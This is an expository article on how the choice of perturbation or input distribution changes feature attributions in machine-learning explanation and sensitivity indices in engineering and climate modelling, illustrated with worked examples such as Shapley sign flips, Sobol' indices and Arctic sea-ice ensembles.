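# How the choice of perturbation distribution shapes conclusions in model explanation

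## Explaining a model by changing its inputs

Many methods explain a model by changing its inputs and recording what happens to the output. The model may be a credit scorer, a medical classifier or a simulator of river flow. These methods treat it as a function, f, that takes a list of values and returns a number. Each input variable is a *feature*, such as an applicant's income, a patient's age, one region of an image or one word of a text. An *attribution* is a number that measures how much a feature contributed to an output, or to the variation among outputs.

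Changing an input requires replacement values, and the *perturbation distribution* is the probability distribution that supplies them. The values might come from the training data, a uniform distribution over some range, or one fixed input such as an all-black image. Software usually has a default distribution, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the choice of distribution among the mathematical choices that users rarely see. Yet this choice alone can determine whether a feature seems to raise or lower an output.

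### A sign that flips

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studies people who change their own data after receiving an explanation, such as a driver who wants a cheaper insurance quote. In one example, small enough to work by hand, the model is f = x₁ − x₂² and the person is at x₁ = 16, x₂ = 4, where the output is 16 − 16 = 0. The problem is to work out how much x₂ contributed to that output.

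The model just adds a term in x₁ to a term in x₂, so a natural answer is the value of the x₂ term at this point minus its average value. Writing E for the average over the perturbation distribution:

contribution of x₂ = −4² − (−E[x₂²]) = E[x₂²] − 16

Vo and colleagues use the Shapley value, a feature's average effect when features join one by one in every possible order. With independent features and an additive model like this one, it comes to the same thing. If x₂ is uniform between a and b, the average of x₂² is (b³ − a³) / 3(b − a). That gives:

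- x₂ uniform on [2, 5]: E[x₂²] = (125 − 8)/9 = 13, and the contribution is 13 − 16 = **−3**.
- x₂ uniform on [2, 8]: E[x₂²] = (512 − 8)/18 = 28, and the contribution is 28 − 16 = **+12**.

The model and the person are the same in both cases. On the narrow range, a value of 4 is fairly high, so it lowers the output below average. On the wide range, 4 is low, so the squared term reduces the output less than it usually would. With the lower end held at 2, the sign of the effect flips once the upper end passes about 5.7.

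The slope of f in x₂ at this point is −8 whatever the range. A driver who wants a lower score should therefore raise x₂, but they couldn't learn this from either Shapley value, −3 or +12. Vo and colleagues take this as a reason not to give people Shapley values as advice, which seems right. But that doesn't make either value wrong. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes such attributions as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" That question refers to the average output, E(f(x)), so it changes with the distribution.

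The example is a *local* explanation because it concerns one prediction, whereas a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Vo and colleagues make this distinction exact by treating an explanation method as a rule that takes an input and a model and returns an explanation. The explanation is global if the rule returns the same one for every input. Local explanations also need a distribution. In the example, −3 and +12 are both local explanations, and they differ because of values of x₂ far from 4.

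### Three steps

The calculation above followed a pattern common to a large family of methods:

1. Choose a perturbation distribution.
2. Run the model on inputs drawn from it.
3. Summarise the outputs as a number for each feature.

Occlusion, a method for images, replaces one patch at a time with zeros and records how far the model's score falls. A permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset, so that each row gets another row's value, and records how far the model's error rises. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fills in missing features with values from *background data*, a set of stored examples, and combines the results over many subsets of features.

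In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fit 26 existing methods into a similar scheme. They describe each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as one prediction or the error over a dataset) and how it summarises the results. These three choices are independent, and the researchers recombined them to build more than 60 new methods. Their family is slightly wider than the one here because a few of the 26 methods handle a missing feature by training a new model without it, so they need no replacement values.

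When the distribution is a single point, that point is called a *baseline*. Sarpong and Commey show how the choice of baseline can change each feature's contribution, using the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets a contribution of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ differs from the input. Replacing a distribution with its mean can also change the result. In the example from Vo and colleagues, the mean of the range [2, 5] is 3.5, and using it as the baseline gives 12.25 − 16 = −3.75 instead of −3.

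Practitioners see this when their tools disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods differ in more than their perturbation distributions, so we can't attribute the low correlation to the distribution alone.

### A different question or a noisier answer

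Computers usually estimate these averages from a finite number of randomly drawn inputs, so the attribution has sampling error. When x₂ is again uniform on [2, 5], an estimate from 100 draws falls within about 1.2 of the exact value of −3 95% of the time. With 10,000 draws, that margin shrinks to about 0.12. With only 10 draws, it is nearly 4, so the estimate will occasionally be positive.

That is also a sign flip, but more draws correct it. The estimate from [2, 5] will never move towards +12, no matter how many draws we take, because +12 is the correct value for a different population.

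Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that, for a broad class of Shapley methods, the attribution against a distribution equals the average of the attributions against single inputs drawn from it. One can therefore estimate it by drawing N inputs, computing an attribution against each, and taking the mean. The usual 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of those attributions divided by √N.

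They tried this on a model of hourly bicycle rentals that had predicted 210 rentals for a certain hour. With 100 comparison inputs, the hour of the day received an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. So the first estimate had the wrong sign and was mostly noise. (KernelSHAP's official software at the time issued a warning to users who supplied *more* than 100 comparison inputs.)

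Merrick and Taly also examined a model of loan defaults that had given a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. Compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, the same three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and then 0.11. This shift is much smaller than the one in the toy example, but it still matters to a rejected applicant who asks whether income played any part. Merrick and Taly argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison group deliberately. A comparison with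 accepted applicants is usually closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know than a comparison with everyone.

The third step also limits what a tight interval can show. In the bicycle model, the average attribution for the hour of the day was close to zero even over the full test set, because large positive and negative values cancelled out. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

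### Height, weight and impossible people

The example from Vo and colleagues assumed that x₁ and x₂ were independent, but real features rarely are. Suppose a model uses height and weight to predict a health outcome for a person who is 195 cm tall and weighs 95 kg. To see what weight contributed to the prediction, a method has to run the model with the height given and the weight treated as unknown.

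*Marginal replacement* draws weights from the background data without regard to height. Some draws will produce a person 195 cm tall who weighs 45 kg. *Conditional replacement* draws weights that are likely given the height, so the replacements come from other very tall people and most of the resulting combinations are realistic. If height and weight were independent, both procedures would give the same result.

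The person of 195 cm and 45 kg is an *off-manifold input*, one from a region where the real data have little or no probability. The model will still return a number for it, but the model was trained on almost no examples from that region, so the number may reflect little more than how the model happens to extrapolate.

Conditional replacement avoids such inputs, but it can assign importance to a feature the model ignores. For example, a model might use height and ignore weight. Knowing that someone weighs 95 kg makes it more likely that they are tall, which shifts the model's expected output, so the explanation assigns some importance to weight.

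Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends movers for hire and uses only whether the applicant is male. In their imaginary population, 90% of applicants are male, and every good lifter is male. For a male applicant who lifts well, the model's output is 1 and the average output is 0.9, so the explanation divides the difference of 0.1 between the two features. Conditional replacement gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, so someone checking the model for sex discrimination would conclude that lifting mattered just as much as sex. Marginal replacement gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting, which matches how the model works, but it requires running the model on a good lifter who is not male, and no such person exists in the population.

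Researchers disagree about which drawback is worse. Merrick and Taly hold that conditional replacement fails to simulate the absence of a feature, because the known features still carry information about the missing one. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) is stricter than both and treats any use of synthetic or out-of-distribution inputs as invalidating the attribution. Much of the disagreement depends on what the explanation is for. Someone auditing the function f wants to know what it would do with the non-male lifter, but that answer is of no use to someone asking what the features indicate about the output in the actual population.

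### The older field of sensitivity analysis

Engineers and scientists varied model inputs long before machine learning had a literature on explanation. *Global sensitivity analysis* studies how a model's output varies when all its inputs vary together over a stated distribution. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's roots to Karl Pearson's correlation ratio of 1905 and Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s. Chemists had a method based on Fourier analysis by the 1970s. In the early 1990s, the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the Sobol' indices, which split the variance of the output among the inputs. A community formed around the global approach in that decade, with support from American national laboratories and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some of its first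 software was used to model nuclear waste.

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers developed their version largely independently. Their best evidence is the methods the two fields share. Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition of a function into simpler terms underlies the Sobol' indices. Machine-learning researchers know it better as functional ANOVA, and many are unaware of its history in sensitivity analysis. Ablation analysis, which changes a model's settings step by step to see which ones matter, closely resembles the older practice of varying one factor at a time. Sensitivity analysts had been grouping inputs for decades before the idea became popular in machine learning.

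The broad claim is hard to dispute, partly because nearly every explanation method fits a definition of sensitivity analysis as the study of how inputs influence outputs. Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim that it covers every conceivable interpretation, and they set aside whether a feature causes the real-world outcome. The historical claim is more consequential because it implies that people explaining machine-learning models could borrow tested practices from sensitivity analysis. One such practice is to define what "important" means for the task before choosing a measure. Scholbeck and colleagues write that in machine learning, the method often determines what importance means.

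"Local" has different meanings in sensitivity analysis and machine learning. In sensitivity analysis, it refers to changes around a single point with the other inputs held fixed, so the slope of −8 is a local result. The attributions of −3 and +12 are local in the machine-learning sense, but they average over the whole range of x₂, as a global sensitivity analysis would.

Scholbeck and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysts often work with simulators built from physical laws, which they can reasonably query across the whole input space. A model trained on correlated data, by contrast, has little or no training data in large regions of that space. Simulation researchers are now also borrowing explanation methods from machine learning. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) pairs global sensitivity analysis, which measures how much an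 input matters, with these methods, which show the direction and shape of each input's effect. It also describes conventional sensitivity methods as often inadequate when inputs depend on one another.

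## How sensitivity indices depend on the input distribution

Sensitivity analysts usually measure an input's importance by its contribution to the variance of the output, and their standard tool is the Sobol' indices. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) describes variance-based methods as the dominant framework for engineering problems with many inputs. The formulas are short enough to work through by hand, so readers can easily see where the input distribution enters them.

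### Splitting the variance

Take a model f with two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, and write f₀ for its average output. The decomposition splits f − f₀ into three pieces:

- f₁ = E[f | X₁] − f₀, the *main effect* of X₁. This is the average output when we know X₁ but not X₂, minus the overall average.
- f₂ = E[f | X₂] − f₀, the main effect of X₂.
- f₁₂ = f − f₀ − f₁ − f₂, the *interaction*, which is whatever remains.

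These pieces add up to f − f₀ by construction. Their variances also add up, but only if no two pieces are correlated.

The main effects f₁ and f₂ each have an average of zero, and they depend on different, independent inputs. The average of their product is therefore the product of their averages, which is zero. For f₁ and f₁₂, hold X₁ fixed and average the interaction over X₂. The result is E[f | X₁] − f₀ − f₁ − E[f₂]. The first three terms cancel by the definition of f₁, and E[f₂] is zero. Since the interaction averages to zero at every value of X₁, it is uncorrelated with any function of X₁. The same argument works for f₂. Mathematicians call such pieces *orthogonal*, and they give:

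Var(f) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + Var(f₁₂)

With more inputs, the decomposition has one piece for every subset of them. It is unique when the inputs are independent and the output has finite variance (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012, *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*). Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so analysts normally report two numbers per input instead.

The *first-order index* is the share of the variance due to the main effect alone:

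Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f)

*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) gives it a practical meaning: it is the expected fall in the output's variance if we could fix Xᵢ. The *total index* also counts every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

Tᵢ = 1 − S(all inputs but i)

Here S(all inputs but i) is the first-order index of the other inputs as a group, so Tᵢ is the share of variance that remains once we know every input except Xᵢ. If Tᵢ is close to zero, an analyst can fix Xᵢ anywhere in its range with almost no effect on the output. With independent inputs, Tᵢ is never smaller than Sᵢ, and the difference is the share due to interactions.

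### Estimation from two sample matrices

Computing these conditional averages directly would take a loop inside a loop. The usual procedure avoids this:

1. Draw two tables, A and B, from the input distribution. Each has N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call this table ABᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of every table. With d inputs, this takes N(d + 2) runs.
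4. Estimate the indices by averaging over the rows:

Tᵢ ≈ mean of ½(f(A) − f(ABᵢ))² / Var(f)

Sᵢ ≈ mean of f(B) × (f(ABᵢ) − f(A)) / Var(f)

Matching rows of A and ABᵢ differ only in input i, so the squared difference between their outputs measures the effect of changing Xᵢ alone. Matching rows of B and ABᵢ share only input i, so any covariance between their outputs must come from Xᵢ.

The input distribution is used in the first step, and the rest is arithmetic on model runs. The column swap in the second step is a form of marginal replacement, which is harmless if the inputs are independent.

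The calculation can require many runs. Lamboni and colleagues used 10,000 rows for a test function with 20 inputs, which takes 220,000 runs. They repeated the calculation 20 times to measure its error, for a total of 4.4 million runs.

### Widening a range

Suppose f = 2X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. A uniform variable on [a, b] has variance (b − a)²/12, which is 1/3 here. Doubling an input quadruples its variance, so X₁ contributes 4/3 to the output variance and X₂ contributes 1/3. The total is 5/3, so X₁'s share is 0.80 and X₂'s is 0.20. The model has no interactions, so these shares are both the first-order and the total indices.

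Widening the range of X₂ to [−3, 3] raises its variance to 3 and the output variance to 13/3. The shares become 0.31 for X₁ and 0.69 for X₂, which reverses the ranking. The two inputs have equal shares when the range of X₂ is [−2, 2].

X₁ contributes 4/3 to the output variance in both cases. Its share fell from 0.80 to 0.31 only because the total grew. A reader who sees just the shares could think something about X₁ had changed, so it helps to report the output variance too.

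Moving an input's range without widening it makes no difference in this model, because the slope is the same everywhere. X₂ could be uniform on [99, 101] and its share would still be 0.20. In most models, the slope varies. In the earlier example with the term −x₂², moving x₂ from [−1, 1] to [9, 11] multiplies the variance of that term by about 1,500, because the curve is much steeper around 10 than around 0.

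### Moving a mean

Location matters in another way when inputs interact. Let f = X₁X₂, where the inputs are independent, both have variance 1, X₁ has mean 0 and X₂ has mean m. We can rewrite the model as:

X₁X₂ = mX₁ + X₁(X₂ − m)

The first term is the main effect of X₁, with variance m², and the second is the interaction, with variance 1, so the output variance is 1 + m². X₂ has no main effect, because X₁ averages to zero whatever value X₂ takes. The total index of X₂ therefore comes only from the interaction and equals 1/(1 + m²).

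| Mean of X₂ | S₁ | T₁ | S₂ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

When the mean of X₂ is 0, all of the variance comes from the interaction between X₁ and X₂. When the mean is 3, the main effect of X₁ accounts for 90% of the variance, and the total index of X₂ drops from 1 to 0.1, even though the function and the spread of each input are unchanged. So we can't say how much the two inputs interact without specifying their distribution, even when the function is simply their product.

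The first-order index of X₂ is zero in every row, including the first, where X₂ matters as much as X₁. *Partial dependence plots*, which machine-learning practitioners use to show the average prediction as one feature varies, have the same weakness. Palar and colleagues point out that the variance of such a curve equals the first-order index before division by the total variance, so the curve for X₂ is flat in this example. They propose drawing a separate curve for each setting of the other inputs, then averaging the standard deviations of these curves. Here each curve is a line with slope X₁, so their average standard deviation is well above zero.

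### Testing how fragile the indices are

An analyst is rarely sure of the input distribution and can't try every alternative. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, search for the small perturbation of the input density that changes the total indices most. They then reweight existing model runs, so the test needs no new ones. For f = 1.5X₁ + 1.25X₂ + X₃ with all inputs uniform on [0, 1], the indices are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. One perturbation lowered all three without changing their relative importance, while another lowered the index of X₁ and raised the other two.

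The test can make indices look more robust than they are. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, tried it on the Lorenz equations, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with one input concentrated near the low end of its range. The indices looked robust only because the algorithm had divided the input space in a way that kept the perturbations very small, and Hart and Gremaud had to change the partition by hand. For the starting distribution, they suggest a wide interval for each input, with more probability near the best estimate.

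### Elementary effects

When one run of a simulator takes hours, hundreds of thousands of runs are out of the question. The statistician Max Morris published a cheaper screening method in 1991. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, set out its formulas. It works like this:

1. Rescale each input's range to [0, 1] and mark p evenly spaced levels on it.
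2. Run the model at a random grid point.
3. Move one input by a fixed step Δ, which is a multiple of 1/(p − 1), and run the model again. The change in output divided by Δ is that input's *elementary effect*.
4. Move a different input from the new point, and continue until every input has moved once. This takes d + 1 runs.
5. Repeat from several random starting points, often between 4 and 15.

Each input then has a few elementary effects. Their mean is μ, their standard deviation is σ, and the mean of their absolute values is μ*. A high σ indicates a curved response or an interaction. μ* is useful because effects of opposite sign can cancel in μ. In the product model with both means at 0, the effect of moving X₂ is proportional to X₁, which is positive about as often as it is negative, so μ for X₂ is close to 0 but μ* is not.

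The input distribution affects elementary effects first through the rescaling. In f = 2X₁ + X₂, moving X₁ across [−1, 1] changes the output by 4, so its elementary effect is 4. The effect of X₂ is 2 if its range is [−1, 1] and 6 if its range is [−3, 3], so widening the range reverses the ranking, as it did for the Sobol' indices. Software that divided by the step in the original units would give 2 for X₁ and 1 for X₂ with either range. If an input is not uniform, analysts usually take steps between quantiles of its distribution, so that the grid has more levels where the input is more likely to be.

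The step size can matter as much as the range. Suppose the output is cos(3πu), where u is an input scaled to [0, 1], and the grid has four levels. The outputs at those levels are 1, −1, 1 and −1. A common step for four levels is 2/3, which always joins two points with equal outputs. Every elementary effect is then zero, even though the output ranges from −1 to 1.

### Derivative-based measures

A related approach replaces the finite step with a slope. The analyst draws points from the input distribution, computes the slope of f with respect to Xᵢ at each point, squares the slopes and averages them:

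νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

The distribution weights the average, so slopes in likely regions count for more. But the average does not account for how widely the input varies. For f = 2X₁ + X₂, the measure is 4 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, whatever their ranges.

A *Poincaré inequality* accounts for the range of Xᵢ through a constant Cᵢ that depends only on the distribution of Xᵢ. The variance involving Xᵢ, which is Tᵢ × Var(f), is at most Cᵢ × νᵢ. The constant is (b − a)²/π² for a uniform input on [a, b] and the input's variance for a normal input. The table applies each measure to f = 2X₁ + X₂.

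| Measure | X₁ on [−1, 1] | X₂ on [−1, 1] | X₂ on [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance contributed | 1.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| Elementary effect, rescaled | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean squared slope | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bound on variance | 1.62 | 0.41 | 3.65 |

Lamboni and colleagues show that ranking inputs by their raw slopes can put them in the wrong order. In their 20-input test function, a normal input with a standard deviation of 0.1 had a mean squared slope of 2,857, while a uniform input on [0, 1] had one of only 1,826. Yet the total index was 0.157 for the uniform input and 0.029 for the normal input. The bounds on these indices, 0.187 for the uniform input and 0.029 for the normal input, give the correct order. For an exponentially distributed input, however, the bound was 7.98, which is uninformative because a total index can't exceed 1.

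The bound is therefore most useful for discarding inputs. If it is near zero, the total index must be too, and *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes this as a form of screening that needs little computation. That holds when the model's code supplies slopes directly or when a small sample is enough. Lamboni and colleagues estimated slopes by changing each input slightly, which took 210,000 runs, hardly fewer than one estimate of the Sobol' indices needed.

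*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) points out that some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite Poincaré constant. One remedy is to weight the model's slopes differently at different input values. For uniform inputs on [0, 1], Lamboni and colleagues cite the weight (1 − 3x + 3x²)/6, which exactly recovers the variance an input contributes if the model is linear in each input.

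Sadeghi and Matwin compared several of these methods on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels by each method and checked how well the digit could be identified from the top-ranked pixels alone. The total Sobol' index, μ* and σ did best, and the derivative-based measure gave inconsistent results. It is unclear how far these results generalise, partly because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and the variance decomposition assumes independent inputs.

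### What fails when inputs are dependent

Let f = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Knowing X₁ tells us something about X₂, so E[f | X₁] is 1.5X₁ rather than X₁. The formulas from the independent case give main effects of 1.5X₁ and 1.5X₂. The interaction must then be −0.5(X₁ + X₂) for the terms to add up to f, even though the model is a plain sum. The three terms are correlated, and their variances add up to 5.25, while the output variance is 3.

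We could just as well split the model into X₁, X₂ and no interaction. When the inputs are independent, only one decomposition has pieces that are all orthogonal to each other, but when they are dependent, there is generally none. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) therefore warns that we can no longer read Sobol' indices as percentages of explained variance.

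The definitions of Sᵢ and Tᵢ still produce numbers, which can look very strange. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, work out the case f = X₁, where X₂ plays no part in the model but has correlation ρ with X₁. If both are standard normal variables, then:

- S₁ = 1 and T₁ = 1 − ρ²
- S₂ = ρ² and T₂ = 0

With ρ = 0.9, the first-order index of X₁ is 1 but its total index is only 0.19, even though the total index would normally include the first-order effect. The input that the model doesn't use has a first-order index of 0.81. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) explains that when inputs are dependent, the first-order index includes the contribution an input shares with the others, while the total index excludes it.

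This can mislead someone who uses total indices to decide which inputs to fix. As ρ approaches 1, both total indices in this example go to zero, but fixing both inputs would remove all of the output's variation.

Each index still has a narrower interpretation. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) notes that the first-order index identifies the input that, if fixed, would most reduce the output's variance. According to Hart and Gremaud, the total index is the relative squared error of the best approximation that doesn't use Xᵢ. This fits the example, since predicting X₁ from X₂ leaves 19% of the variance unexplained.

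The two-matrix estimator also needs changing when inputs are dependent. Swapping a column from B into A breaks the dependence and can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a person who is 195 cm tall and weighs 45 kg. For f = X₁ with ρ = 0.9, the swap gives X₁ a total index of 1, which would be correct for independent inputs, but the correct value here is 0.19. Getting this value requires drawing the new X₁ from its distribution given X₂, as Hart and Gremaud do. This is conditional replacement, so sensitivity analysis also involves a choice between marginal and conditional replacement.

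Some analysts report both indices that include an input's influence through correlated inputs and indices that exclude it. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses two of each per input to check algorithms for fairness.

### Decompositions for dependent inputs

Other researchers have tried to repair the decomposition itself. In 2007, Giles Hooker built on Charles Stone's 1994 work to propose a *generalised functional ANOVA*. It fits all the pieces together, rather than computing each from a conditional average, so that their sum is as close as possible to f under the actual input distribution. It also requires each piece to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of the same inputs. The interaction of X₁ and X₂ must therefore be uncorrelated with any function of X₁ alone, but the main effects of X₁ and X₂ may be correlated with each other. This weaker condition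 is called *hierarchical orthogonality*. For f = X₁ + X₂, the method sensibly gives main effects X₁ and X₂ and no interaction.

When inputs are dependent, sensitivity indices can no longer be read as simple shares of variance. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, define the index of each piece of the decomposition as its variance plus its covariances with the other pieces, divided by the output variance. These indices add up to 1, but they can be negative. For example, if f = 2X₁ + X₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8, the output variance is 4 + 1 − 3.2 = 1.8. The index of X₁ is then (4 − 1.6)/1.8 = 1.33, and the index of X₂ is (1 − 1.6)/1.8 = −0.33.

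A share of −33% is hard to explain, and Iooss and Prieur regard negative values as a conceptual problem. They favour Shapley effects, which divide the variance into shares that are never negative. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, instead report the variance and the covariances separately, as a structural and a correlative contribution. Here they are 4 and −1.6 for X₁, and 1 and −1.6 for X₂. This seems clearer to me than a single negative share, although it doesn't provide the single ranking that many users want.

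The theory also restricts the input distribution. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, assume that the inputs fill a box and that the density never falls below some positive minimum inside it. Height and weight break this assumption, because a box that covers both ranges includes combinations that no person has. Chastaing and colleagues use a looser condition, which compares the joint density with the density the inputs would have if they were independent, but even a pair of correlated normal inputs fails it. Il Idrissi and colleagues use a much weaker condition, which is roughly that no group of inputs is an exact function of another and that the dependence is not perfect.

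However, their decomposition is unique only given the particular geometric construction they use to build each piece, and they note that a different construction could lead to a different decomposition. They name estimation as the main obstacle to practical use. Ferrere and colleagues have since reduced estimation to fitting coefficients by least squares for inputs that meet their density condition, though they present their algorithm as a proof of concept. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) offers a method for models built from many decision trees.

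Categorical data with many empty combinations remain a problem. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) finds that several decompositions of such data can be equally valid, and attributes this to the data rather than the algorithm. For instance, if every nurse in a dataset works in the north and every driver in the south, a difference between the predictions for nurses and drivers could be due to job or region, and running the algorithm again on the same records will not show which.

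## Lessons from engineering and climate models

The formulas for sensitivity indices take the input distribution as given, but someone has to choose that distribution. Climate modellers have long experience with this problem. Their models divide the atmosphere into grid cells that are often a hundred kilometres wide, which is too coarse to show individual clouds, so the models approximate clouds with simplified equations. These equations contain adjustable constants, or *parameters*, that nobody can measure directly, such as one that might control how bright low clouds are. In a sensitivity analysis of a climate model, these parameters play the role that features play in model explanation.

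A distribution over parameters means something different from a distribution over loan applicants. Applicants differ from one another, and the lender has records of them. A cloud parameter normally has one value in the model. Its distribution represents how unsure the modellers are about what that value should be, and they have no dataset to draw the distribution from.

### How a perturbed parameter ensemble works

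A *perturbed parameter ensemble* is a set of model runs that each use a different combination of parameter values. Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2026), in *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*, describe current practice and argue that climate centres should use these ensembles much more. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts pick the uncertain parameters and set a range for each.
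2. The climate model runs once at each of a modest number of settings sampled from those ranges.
3. Statisticians fit an *emulator*, a fast model that predicts the climate model's output from the parameter values.
4. The emulator predicts the output at a huge number of further settings, and the analysts use these predictions to divide the output variance among the parameters.

The emulator makes this analysis practical by reducing the number of model runs. With ten parameters and 1,000 rows per table, the two-table estimate of the Sobol' indices takes 12,000 runs. According to Carslaw and colleagues, 5 to 10 runs per parameter usually give a useful emulator, so 50 to 100 runs would be enough here. The emulator built from those runs can then make millions of predictions.

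The first step, choosing the parameters and their ranges, relies most on judgement. Carslaw and colleagues list it among the barriers to wider use, partly because it often needs several developers who each know a different part of the model.

### Arctic sea ice in 139 runs

In *Global sensitivity analysis using the ultra-low resolution Energy Exascale Earth System Model* (2022), Tezaur, Peterson and colleagues applied this approach to the Arctic. They varied nine parameters of the US Department of Energy's climate model: four for clouds, three for sea ice and two for the ocean. They based the ranges on earlier studies and gave every parameter a uniform distribution. To save time, they used a very coarse version of the model, which runs more than 100 times faster than the standard one. Each run simulated 75 years under pre-industrial conditions, and they averaged the outputs over the last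 25.

They launched 212 runs, and 138 of them reached year 75. A run with the baseline settings brought the total to 139. These took about a million processor hours, and the standard version of the model would have needed about 114 million.

Their emulator was a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar settings give similar outputs. It measures the similarity of two settings z and z′ as:

exp(−½ Σ ((zᵢ − zᵢ′)/lᵢ)²)

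The length lᵢ is roughly how far parameter i has to move before the output changes much, and the fitting procedure estimates it from the runs. The emulator also gives an error estimate, which grows with distance from the completed runs. Tezaur and colleagues drew 1,000 random functions consistent with the runs and computed the indices for each one. The spread in the results shows how uncertain the indices are with so few runs.

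The cloud parameters had the most influence. For all six outputs, including sea ice extent and air temperature, even the lowest estimates of the cloud parameters' total indices were above the highest estimates for the other five parameters. The most influential parameter affects cloud brightness, and its first-order index was at least 0.4 for every output in every season. Another cloud parameter had a first-order index below 0.03 for one output but a total index above 0.20, so it affected that output almost entirely through interactions with other parameters.

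The uniform distributions may have affected these results. One sea ice parameter, the rate at which ponds of meltwater drain, ranged from 1.15 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ per second, with a baseline of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶. A uniform distribution over that range puts 99% of the draws above the baseline. If the modellers had drawn the logarithm of the rate uniformly, about half would have fallen on each side. For the drag between ice and ocean, 97% of draws were likewise above the baseline. Neither parameter had much influence in the study. That might also be true with logarithmic draws, but so few runs used low values that they provide very little evidence about what happens there.

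The 74 unfinished runs are a second concern. If they were concentrated in one region of the parameter space, the emulator had little training data there, yet the indices still average over that region.

### Ruling out settings with observations

Some of the completed runs lost all their Arctic sea ice, while in others the ice seemed to grow exponentially. Tezaur and colleagues took this as a sign that their ranges were wide enough. But extreme runs can also distort the results. Low clouds should generally warm the Arctic surface in winter, yet across these runs more low cloud went with lower temperatures. Tezaur and colleagues suggest that the ice-free runs may be responsible, and note that there are no observations of an ice-free Arctic winter to check them against. It is similarly difficult to check a model's output for the person who is 195 cm tall and weighs 45 kg.

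Climate modellers have a remedy called *history matching*. They compare the output at each setting with observations and discard the settings that fit badly. A common score is the *implausibility*:

|observed value − emulator's prediction| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

Here V₁ is the variance of the observation error, V₂ is that of the emulator's error, and V₃ is that of the error the climate model would have even at its best setting. Modellers often discard settings that score above 3. Suppose the observed ice extent is 12 million km², the emulator predicts 8 million and the square root is 1 million. The score is then 4, so they would discard the setting. With a less certain emulator, the square root might be 2 million and the score 2, so they would keep the setting at least until more runs had improved the emulator.

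These error estimates need care. Carslaw and colleagues note that an ensemble may involve millions of emulated settings and thousands of observations, so nobody can inspect each comparison by hand. If no setting fits the observations, the model's equations are probably wrong, though an underestimated observation error could also be the cause.

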